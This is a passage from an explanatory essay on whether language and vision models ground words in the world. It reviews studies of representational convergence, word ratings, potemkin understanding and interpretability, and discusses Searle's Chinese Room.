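However, conceptual role doesn't seem to determine reference. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing in exactly the same ways, but they would have been talking about different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly point out that there are indefinitely many coherent networks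 of representations, so something other than coherence must explain why a system's network fits the actual world.

Ned Block proposed in 1986 that meaning has two components, a conceptual role inside the head and a relation to the world outside it. On this view both sides could be partly right, because language models may have much of the first component, while the argument about causal chains and selection concerns the second. Another response extends the conceptual role to include perception and action, so that part of the meaning of "dog" is that seeing a dog prompts the word. On that view, images do matter, because they give a word connections that text can't.

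### Grounding inside the network

Researchers have also looked for grounding in the workings of trained models. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, without access to the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that its internal states encode the position on the board. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal activity that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed one square from "yours" to "mine" in this activity, the network's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board.

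The experiment shows that the network uses the information it carries, and training presumably kept the states because they improved its predictions. But Othello is an unusually easy case. The list of moves determines the position, so the network may only be tracking a property of the text. A description of a dog doesn't determine how many legs the dog has in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to restricted domains and note that ordinary text has no fixed rules like Othello's.

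Wu, Ma and colleagues explicitly address the symbol grounding problem in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025). They trained models on child-directed speech in which each word had two separate tokens, one for describing the surroundings and one for what someone said. Nothing in the input marked the two as related, but the models learned that the surroundings-token for a ball makes the spoken word "ball" more likely. The connection formed mainly in the middle layers, where attention heads collected information about the surroundings and used it to predict the word. They also found this behaviour in dialogue with images and in a different type of network, but not in an older type that processes text strictly in sequence.

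This notion of grounding differs from the one on which Harnad disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière. The network processes a token for the surroundings as another vector, so the study explains how a model connects one kind of input with another. If image patches replaced the tokens, the result would be sensorimotor grounding. The same is true of the mechanism that Assouel and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL, which links a phrase such as "red square" to a position in the picture.

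The studies are still relevant to reference, because both conditions concern internal states that researchers have to identify. Researchers can change a state and observe the output to show which states carry the information and whether the model uses it. The selection condition also requires a claim about how the state arose, and following a model through training helps to support that claim. A researcher could train a second copy of CLIP on the same photographs with shuffled captions. If the state that detects dogs forms only when the captions match, its usefulness for predicting true captions is part of the reason it exists.

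## Whether seeing changes what words represent

A language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on pictures may both represent dogs as more like wolves than teapots. *Structural similarity* is the extent to which two systems represent the same things as alike, whatever their internal states consist of. A table of road distances and a map of the same towns have much the same structure, although one consists of numbers and the other of dots. If text alone gives a model the same structure as pictures would, adding pictures should barely change how it represents words.

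### Comparing neighbours

Researchers compare two models by looking at how the embeddings within each model relate to one another. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because the seventeenth number in one model's embedding has no connection with the seventeenth in the other's. To compare a language model with a vision model, they give captions to the first and the matching pictures to the second, then check whether captions with similar embeddings go with pictures with similar embeddings.

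One common measure is *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in model A, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ items closest to it in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

This invented example has five concepts and $k=2$. The vision model groups things that look alike, and the language model groups things that people mention together.

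| Concept | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, bone | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Bone | stick, cat | dog, stick | 1 |
| Stick | bone, cat | dog, bone | 1 |

Seven of the ten places match, so the score is 0.7. This is only 0.2 above chance, because random lists would score 0.5 on average with four candidates for two places. The chance score is $k/(n-1)$, which falls to about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Having so few concepts also makes some neighbours odd. The cat is on the vision model's list for the stick only because the dog and the wolf are even less like a stick.

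### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and texts are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger and better models recover more of the reality behind them.

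Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than those that did badly. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$. More surprisingly, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. CLIP's image encoders matched language models best, as one would expect from their training, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet reduced the match.

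The highest scores were about 0.16 out of 1, roughly 16 times chance, but most neighbours were not shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models' representations would become more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best of the remaining options. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would stop two large models from solving the same problem in different, needlessly complicated ways.

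These reasons don't yet explain why a vision model and a language model should end up in the same place. For that, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made up of separate events, in which each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A contrastive model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, its embeddings $f$ satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)\approx\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

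where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that dogs turn up 10% of the time, leads 5% of the time and both together 4% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide only 0.5% of the time. The ratio is 8, and its logarithm is about 2.1. Because pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, the picture of a dog and the picture of a lead coincide exactly as often as the two descriptions do. Both models therefore arrive at 2.1, and at the same value as each other for every other pair.

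Real pictures and texts don't correspond one to one. A photograph shows a car's exact pose, which its caption leaves out, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that a reviewer gave Huh and colleagues. They accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases and suggest that the information two kinds of data share may limit how similar the models can become. In support, they found that more detailed captions raised the similarity score. They also derived one arrangement of colours from words that occur together in text and another from colours that occur together in images. The two were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

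If the hypothesis is right, a language model could learn some of the structure of the visible world without any images. Huh and colleagues suggest that training on images and text together might then help mainly by reducing the number of examples a model needs.

### Similarity that comes from size

Larger models can score as more similar even if their representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One is the number of dimensions in the embeddings. Some measures use all pairwise similarities at once, and for these the score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. The other is the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high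 score by luck. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance alone can produce. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of them exceed, the corrected score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

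$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 therefore becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original study's design. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the overall arrangement, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is a weaker version of the platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

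### More pictures to choose from

The surviving result still depends on a collection of 1,024 image-caption pairs. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues started from the same images and captions but searched for their nearest neighbours in collections of up to 15 million pairs. In a small collection, both models may match a car to some other vehicle because nothing closer is available. Among millions of pairs, the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption naming the same make, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

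The score for a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Some decline was to be expected, because picking the same ten items out of 15 million is much harder than picking them out of 1,024. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. One of those pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which is a generous comparison. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder are a fairer comparison because they learned from different data in different ways.

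Some agreement remained, since a score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance in a collection of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. At 15 million pairs, that means 150,000 neighbours for each item. The models evidently agree on broad categories, such as which pictures and captions concern cars, but rarely on which cars are most alike.

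This also changes the meaning of Gröger and colleagues' result. Their ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1%, so what they call local agreement is agreement about broad categories too.

The claim that better language models come closer to vision models did not hold up well either. In a collection of a million pairs, the trend disappeared with ten neighbours and returned when the researchers used 1% of the collection. They also repeated the original small test with 55 language models, including newer ones. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense completion. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models were more capable but no closer to DINOv2. The researchers tried four sizes of DINOv2 but did not improve the vision and language models together, so better vision models might still restart the trend.

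Short captions could explain the disagreement over details, since a language model can't represent a pose that the caption doesn't mention. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with descriptions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini. Longer descriptions improved agreement only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Across the full ranking of pairwise similarities, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other.

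They interpret this as disagreement about fine detail, but that fits poorly with the higher proportion, 77–85%, among pictures of the same class, where only fine detail can differ. The test with larger collections is better evidence for their interpretation. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that current vision and language models share one representation, though the models do share much coarse structure.

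### Language as the endpoint

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that models converge on the structure of language rather than of reality. It bases this on a measure that can differ by direction. The measure takes an item's neighbours in one model, finds their neighbours in a second model, and checks whether the original item is among them. This succeeded 57.7% of the time when the language model came first and the vision model second, compared with 56.6% in the other direction. Starting with the language model did better in 530 of 638 pairs of models. The difference was larger for models of three-dimensional shapes, at three percentage points.

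Zhang and colleagues take the difference to mean that other models are moving towards language. But the gap stayed about the same from small models to very large ones, and it should change with size if models approach language as they grow. Their own simulations also show that the gap can arise just because one model packs its embeddings more tightly than the other, and language models' embeddings were among the most tightly packed. The comparison with vision models uses 1,024 pairs from the same Wikipedia dataset as the original study, so it too concerns broad categories. A one-point difference under these conditions is weak evidence that all models are moving towards language.

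### Agreement between models and reference to the world

Even if the hypothesis had survived every test and vision and language models arranged everything identically, this would not show that their states refer to anything in the world. As with Søgaard's proposal, a match between two sets of vectors only connects representations with each other. Structural similarity also leaves open which thing each representation stands for. A map that shows only the distances between three towns could also depict three other towns with the same distances between them.

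*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that without an account of what fixes a representation's content, the platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test partly answers this, because it shows that the agreement about neighbours is too strong to be a coincidence. But a real correlation does not establish what either set of representations is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds share structure, but calls the further claim that they converge to a "statistical model of reality" unmotivated. It objects that such a model is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

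That last objection seems too strong. Huh and colleagues can say clearly enough that embeddings come to reflect the probabilities with which things occur together. A more practical difficulty is that the web samples the world unevenly. For example, people photograph and write about weddings much more often than drains. Models that learn from both photographs and text could agree because they reflect the same human interests.

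Convergence would still be relevant to reference. If independently trained models arrange their representations of dogs and wolves similarly, the most likely explanation is that the animals have influenced both models through pictures and sentences. That supports the claim that the models' states carry information about animals. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, reference also requires that training kept those states because they carry that information, and a similarity score doesn't show how a state arose.

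### Word ratings by people and models

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people to examine what text can teach. It uses two published collections of word ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people, and analyses about 4,442 words that occur in both, including abstract ones such as "justice". People had rated, for example, how pleasant or exciting a word is, and how much they experience the thing by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

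Four models rated the same words with nearly the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. For each model, the table gives the number of features on which the researchers found no sign that the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of feature | Number of features | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
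|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement, such as pleasantness | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory, such as smell | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Models can evidently learn a great deal from text about whether people find something pleasant. GPT-3.5's average pleasantness ratings correlated with people's at 0.90. Models learn less from text about the senses and least about movement, perhaps because people seldom write about the muscles they use in actions such as opening a jar.

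To estimate what images add, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM on all 18 features. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, improved most on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings, including touch and how easily people can picture a thing. How strongly a feature correlated with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

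This is suggestive, but the models in each pair differ in much more than images, and OpenAI and Google have published little about how they trained them. GPT-4 also caught up with people on taste, which has almost no correlation with vision in the human ratings. In the comparison with individual people, it fell short by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5. Training on images is unlikely to explain this improvement, so at least part of GPT-4's progress probably came from being a better language model.

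Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. They count this in favour of their conclusion because DeepSeek-V3 was also weaker on sensory and motor features. But if it matches GPT-4, a text-only model can evidently make up much of the difference that they attribute to images.

### How a picture can reveal a sweet smell

In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested what vision models represent about properties that nobody can photograph. They used 1,854 kinds of object and 278 attributes, such as "smells sweet" or "is dangerous". For each attribute, they trained a linear probe on a model's embeddings of some objects and tested it on others.

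Image encoders trained together with language did slightly better than language models. Encoders trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on attributes about an object's function or general knowledge of it.

The probe learns from labelled examples, and if several of them are flowers, it can predict that a rose smells sweet by detecting that a rose looks like a flower. The result therefore shows that the embeddings group sweet-smelling things together well enough for a probe to find them, but not that they hold anything about smell itself. A language model's probe can succeed in the same indirect way, since words for flowers also occur in similar sentences.

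This helps explain why Oneata and colleagues found so little difference between text and images while Xu and colleagues found text-only models lacking. Xu and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples, asked for a rating rather than a yes or no, and included abstract words. Oneata and colleagues covered only concrete objects, whose categories largely predict their attributes. Their language models also had only about two billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might have beaten the image encoders.

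### The bias in verbal ratings

Both comparisons measure models against people's responses to words, which may favour models trained on text. Oneata and colleagues acknowledge that lists of attributes are biased towards what people can easily put into words. Someone asked about roses will write that they smell sweet, but is unlikely to describe how the smell differs from that of lilies. The attributes people list are the ones most likely to occur in a language model's training text.

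GPT-4o also supplied many of the labels in their study, because the original lists had gaps. The number of things labelled "tastes good" rose from 28 to 335. In a check of ten attributes, GPT-4o reproduced 94–100% of the labels that people had given. It therefore rarely missed an attribute that people had listed, but the check didn't test whether the hundreds of added labels are right. To avoid depending entirely on these labels, the researchers also used a second dataset, in which people rated a fixed list of sensory and other attributes.

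Xu and colleagues first asked GPT models how much they experienced something through the senses, but got replies that the models had no body. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience it. The ratings therefore test knowledge about experience, and a person born without a sense of smell could still give "rose" a high rating for smell by relying on what others have said.

The objection is strong against the claim that high scores show text is enough, but it does little to explain the low scores. Text-only models did badly on sensory and motor features even though the test was in text, and a test that people could take without words might show a larger gap.

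### Nails, eagles and milk in coffee

One alternative is to measure how quickly people respond to a picture. In a standard experiment, people read that someone hammered a nail into the wall, then see a picture of a nail and say whether the sentence mentioned it. They tend to answer faster if the nail is horizontal, as the sentence implies, than if it is vertical. Many psychologists take this as evidence that understanding a sentence partly involves simulating the scene, though the effect could also be a by-product of understanding the sentence in words.

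Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted the experiment for models. They checked whether a sentence's embedding was closer to a picture that fits it than to one that doesn't. For example, a sentence about an eagle in the sky should be closer to a picture of an eagle with its wings spread, and one about an eagle in a nest to a picture with the wings folded. Coffee with milk should match a picture of brown coffee, and coffee without milk a picture of black coffee. They tested ImageBind, a model that connects several kinds of data, on both pictures and sounds, three CLIP models on pictures, and an audio model on sounds.

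| Implied feature | Example | Models sensitive to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in the sky or in a nest | All four |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | ImageBind and the largest CLIP model |
| Orientation | A nail in a wall or a floor | None |
| Apparent size | A bottle in the fridge or at the end of a counter | None |
| Loudness | A baby crying beside you or down the hall | None |

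The colour result is weaker than it looks, because ImageBind uses that same CLIP model's encoders and there were only 12 sets of sentences and pictures. Even the significant differences in similarity were only about 0.01.

A second experiment added plain statements, such as "The nail was horizontal," to find where the failures arose. ImageBind matched these statements to the right pictures, so its image embeddings do represent orientation. But its embedding of the hammering sentence was no closer to the right statement than to the wrong one, so the problem was in inferring the orientation from the text. For size and loudness, ImageBind failed at both the matching and the inference.

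GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, showed no sensitivity to any of the implied features in the written part of this test. Jones and colleagues see this as consistent with the idea that learning from images helps. The evidence is weak because the overall difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind was not statistically significant. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, so we can infer little from its failure about what a larger model could learn from text.

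In data from earlier experiments, people took about 47 milliseconds longer to respond when the picture did not fit the sentence. ImageBind's similarity scores predicted some of the variation in response times, mainly for shape. The delay remained after the researchers accounted for those scores, so something that these models' embeddings don't capture also affects people's responses. In another experiment, ViLT, which processes words and pictures together in one network, predicted responses to implied shape better than CLIP, despite having much less training data. How a model combines words and pictures may therefore matter as much as how many pictures it learns from.

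### Arrangement and use

The benefits attributed to images differ from study to study, but so do the tasks and the models.

| Study | Task | Models | Apparent benefit of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Rate words on a scale | Chatbots, mostly from 2023 | Greatest for features related to vision, but mixed up with general progress |
| Oneata and colleagues | Predict an object's attributes with a probe | Image encoders and small language models | Slight |
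| Jones and colleagues | Match a sentence with an implied feature | CLIP-type models and GPT-2 | Possible for shape, unproven for the rest |

None of these studies compares the same language model before and after training with images. The pairs of models in Qin and colleagues' study of categories come closer. In those pairs, training with images seems to have changed how well the models used words more than how they organised them.

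## What understanding requires

Someone who can point to a bicycle and name it usually knows much more about it, such as that it is a vehicle and needs a chain to work. A model that outputs "bicycle" for a photograph may have learned all, some or none of this. People use the word "understanding" for several things that a person usually has together, but a model may have some of them without the others. The dispute over whether models understand is therefore partly about which of these things the word should mean.

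### Five things called understanding

| Kind of understanding | What it means for the bicycle | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable use | The model applies the word to bicycles and to nothing else | Show it a folded bicycle, a penny-farthing, a moped and an empty bike lane |
| Connections and consequences | It relates bicycles to vehicles, wheels and riders, and draws the right conclusions | Ask, in several wordings, whether a shop that sells only four-wheeled vehicles sells bicycles |
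| Causal model | It represents how the parts make the bicycle go, steer and stop | Remove or move a part in the picture and ask what will happen when someone pedals |
| Aboutness | Some state inside the model is about bicycles | Find the state, trace its causes and establish why training kept it |
| Conscious grasp | The model experiences something when it recognises the bicycle | No agreed test exists |

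Correct answers can establish whether a model uses a word reliably, but not what its internal states are about, since on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account this depends on the states' causes and training history.

The causal test has to use changes that the model is unlikely to have read about. Cyclists often write about broken chains, so a correct answer about one may come from memory. Few people have described a bicycle whose chain runs around both wheels, but a model that represents how the parts work could infer that the chain would interfere with steering.

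People fail this test too. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson found in *The Science of Cycology* (2006) that many people think the chain goes around both wheels. Cycling experts made fewer such mistakes but still made some. So people can name and even ride a bicycle without knowing how it works. Similarly, a model that lacks one kind of understanding may still have another.

### From competence to understanding

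In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite this to show how divided the field was. Those who credit models with understanding mostly argue from what the models can do:

1. A model passes varied tests of a concept, such as naming bicycles and answering questions about them.
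2. When people pass such tests, the best explanation is that they understand the concept.
3. The same explanation is the best one for the model.
4. So the model probably understands the concept.

Everyone relies on the second premise in daily life, since nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. The third premise also has some support. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that imitates intelligence by looking up a stored reply to every possible input. No real model can work this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model that answers new questions well must therefore have learned regularities that cover them.

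A model that does well on a test may have learned the wrong regularities. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument, for example that people who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, a language model from 2018, did nearly as well as people. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the answer. After they changed the dataset to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing.

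Mitchell and Krakauer add that much larger models could exploit correlations too subtle for anyone to find, in which case any test might mislead. This worry weakens as the tests become more varied. If a model's correlations also gave the right answers about bicycles with missing and rearranged parts, they would reflect how bicycles work, and it would be odd to call them spurious. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves ask whether such correlations should count as spurious.

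A test-taker can also fail despite having the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording confused her. A language model may assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one but be unable to answer in the required format. Comparisons between people and models are also unfair when only the people get instructions and practice trials.

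So the argument from competence gives some support, but limited support, to the claim that a model understands. The support is strongest for reliable use and for connections between concepts, which tests measure fairly directly. Competence is evidence of a causal model only if the tests include unfamiliar changes, such as the edited animals that misled the models of 2025.

### From strange errors to a lack of understanding

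The opposite argument starts from mistakes that no person would make. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that it didn't rhyme. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

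They argue that an exam can show whether a student understands a subject, even though it covers only a tiny part of it, because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake.

Formally, an *interpretation* $f$ of a concept labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

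$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

Anyone who gets the keystone questions right therefore has the concept right. If models can have interpretations outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, the guarantee no longer holds for them. The full argument has four steps:

1. A person who answers the keystone questions about a concept correctly understands the concept.
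2. Models answer keystone questions correctly and then misapply the concept.
3. So models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, and keystone questions are not a valid test for them.
4. So the models that do this don't understand the concepts.

To test the second step, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition as the keystone. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to classify examples of the same concepts, write new examples and edit existing ones. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where random guessing is right half the time, the researchers doubled the rate so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

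| Task | Average potemkin rate | Range across models | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | about 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

In another test, models produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was a valid example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement between the two answers and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models that write out their reasoning before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

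*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the first step, arguing that a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Lawson's results on bicycles support this objection. The post also objects that the study has no human baseline. It overcorrects by halving all the potemkin rates, since the researchers had doubled only the rates for classification.

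Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated stricter keystones that required correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions. If this means getting all ten right, a model that is right 90% of the time would succeed on only about 35% of concepts ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$). They also give examples of mistakes they think people who understand the concept wouldn't make. This is plausible for many of the examples, but a measured human error rate would be better evidence.

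The results of a second, automated test need similarly careful interpretation. After answering an exam question correctly, each model wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. On average, the grade was not the expected one in 31% of cases, which was doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the model can also miss its own mistakes. However, a wrong grade for a right answer counts as much as a wrong answer. If mistakes in answering and grading were independent, a model that was right 81% of the time at each would produce the same 31% ($2\times 0.19\times 0.81\approx 0.31$).

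The last step of the argument is the weakest. By the formal definition, a model fails to understand a concept if it gets even one case wrong, and few people would meet that standard for "bicycle". The third step is much stronger. Even the LessWrong critic doubts that people who define a concept correctly would then misapply it 20–30% of the time. A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will use a concept than most people would expect.

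Naming things in pictures correctly is not enough for understanding. A classifier can learn to name bicycles without learning anything about riding, whereas a child who names them correctly has probably seen someone ride one and knows roughly what they are for. Consistency is not enough either, because a model can be consistently wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures how consistently models apply medical concepts separately from how often they repeat known mistakes about them.

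### The Chinese Room with a camera

The philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything just because it runs the right program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He speaks no Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to send out in reply to the ones he receives, and people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that could read a short story about a restaurant and answer questions such as whether the customer had eaten the hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument in roughly this form:

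1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program by hand without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

Many critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Defenders of the *virtual mind reply* say that running the program could create a mind separate from Searle's. If someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer won't describe Searle's breakfast, so this other mind might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

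The *robot reply* is the most relevant to models trained on images. It puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have links to the things they name. Searle responds that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since they add causal links to the world. He also argues that the camera only sends more symbols into the room, and that he would follow rules for those as well, without knowing that they came from a camera or that his output moved the robot's legs.

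Suppose the rulebook is now CLIP. A small colour photograph of a bicycle enters the room as a list of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). Searle spends years multiplying and adding, using the parameters of the trained image encoder, and gets a list of 512 numbers that matches the embedding of "A photo of a bicycle." He still doesn't know that the picture shows a bicycle. A trained encoder therefore doesn't refute the second premise, even though it is a neural network, because a person can calculate a neural network by hand.

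But training does affect what follows from Searle's argument. People wrote the rules of Schank's program, whereas photographs of actual bicycles helped to set CLIP's parameters. In his 1980 reply to Searle, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world, which doesn't show that every link would fail. A trained encoder might be a better link. Anyone who credits it with understanding because of its training can still accept Searle's conclusion, which is only that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

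Searle's claim that a camera just adds symbols is also less convincing for pixels than for Chinese characters. If he guessed that the numbers were colours, he could fill in a grid of squares and see the bicycle. The philosopher Tim Crane similarly argued that if the man in the room began to act in the world of Chinese speakers, he would gradually learn what the characters meant. Searle could fairly reply that the man would be using his own eyes and knowledge of bicycles, which the program doesn't supply. But the bicycle example still shows that the camera's numbers have a structure that comes from the scene.

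It is doubtful that the whole system lacks understanding just because the man does, whether or not the system has a camera. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. They compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Similarly, we can learn little about what billions of multiplications can do together from a man who multiplies two numbers at a time. The Churchlands' comparison weakens Searle's intuition but doesn't show that the system understands.

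Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He thought that other materials might have the same causal powers as brains, but he never explained which of those powers produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a given model has them.

### Mechanisms inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in how a model produces its answers. They assume, like many philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They then distinguish three levels, here applied to bicycles:

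- *Conceptual understanding*: one internal feature unites photographs of bicycles, drawings of them and words for them in different languages.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: the model connects that feature with others to represent facts, such as that the Tour de France is a bicycle race, and updates them when the facts change.
- *Principled understanding*: a compact mechanism replaces many separately memorised facts.

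Bicycle gears illustrate what the last level adds. The number of wheel turns per turn of the pedals is the number of teeth on the front chainring divided by the number on the rear sprocket, so a 48-tooth chainring and a 16-tooth sprocket give three turns. With 10 chainring sizes and 20 sprocket sizes, a model could memorise 200 results or learn to divide. Beckmann and Queloz discuss *grokking*, in which a network seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if a rule had replaced the memorised list.

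The main example of a concept is from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers trained a second network to break down the model's internal activity into a few features at a time, chosen from millions. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, so it was more specific than a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model's output claimed that it was the bridge.

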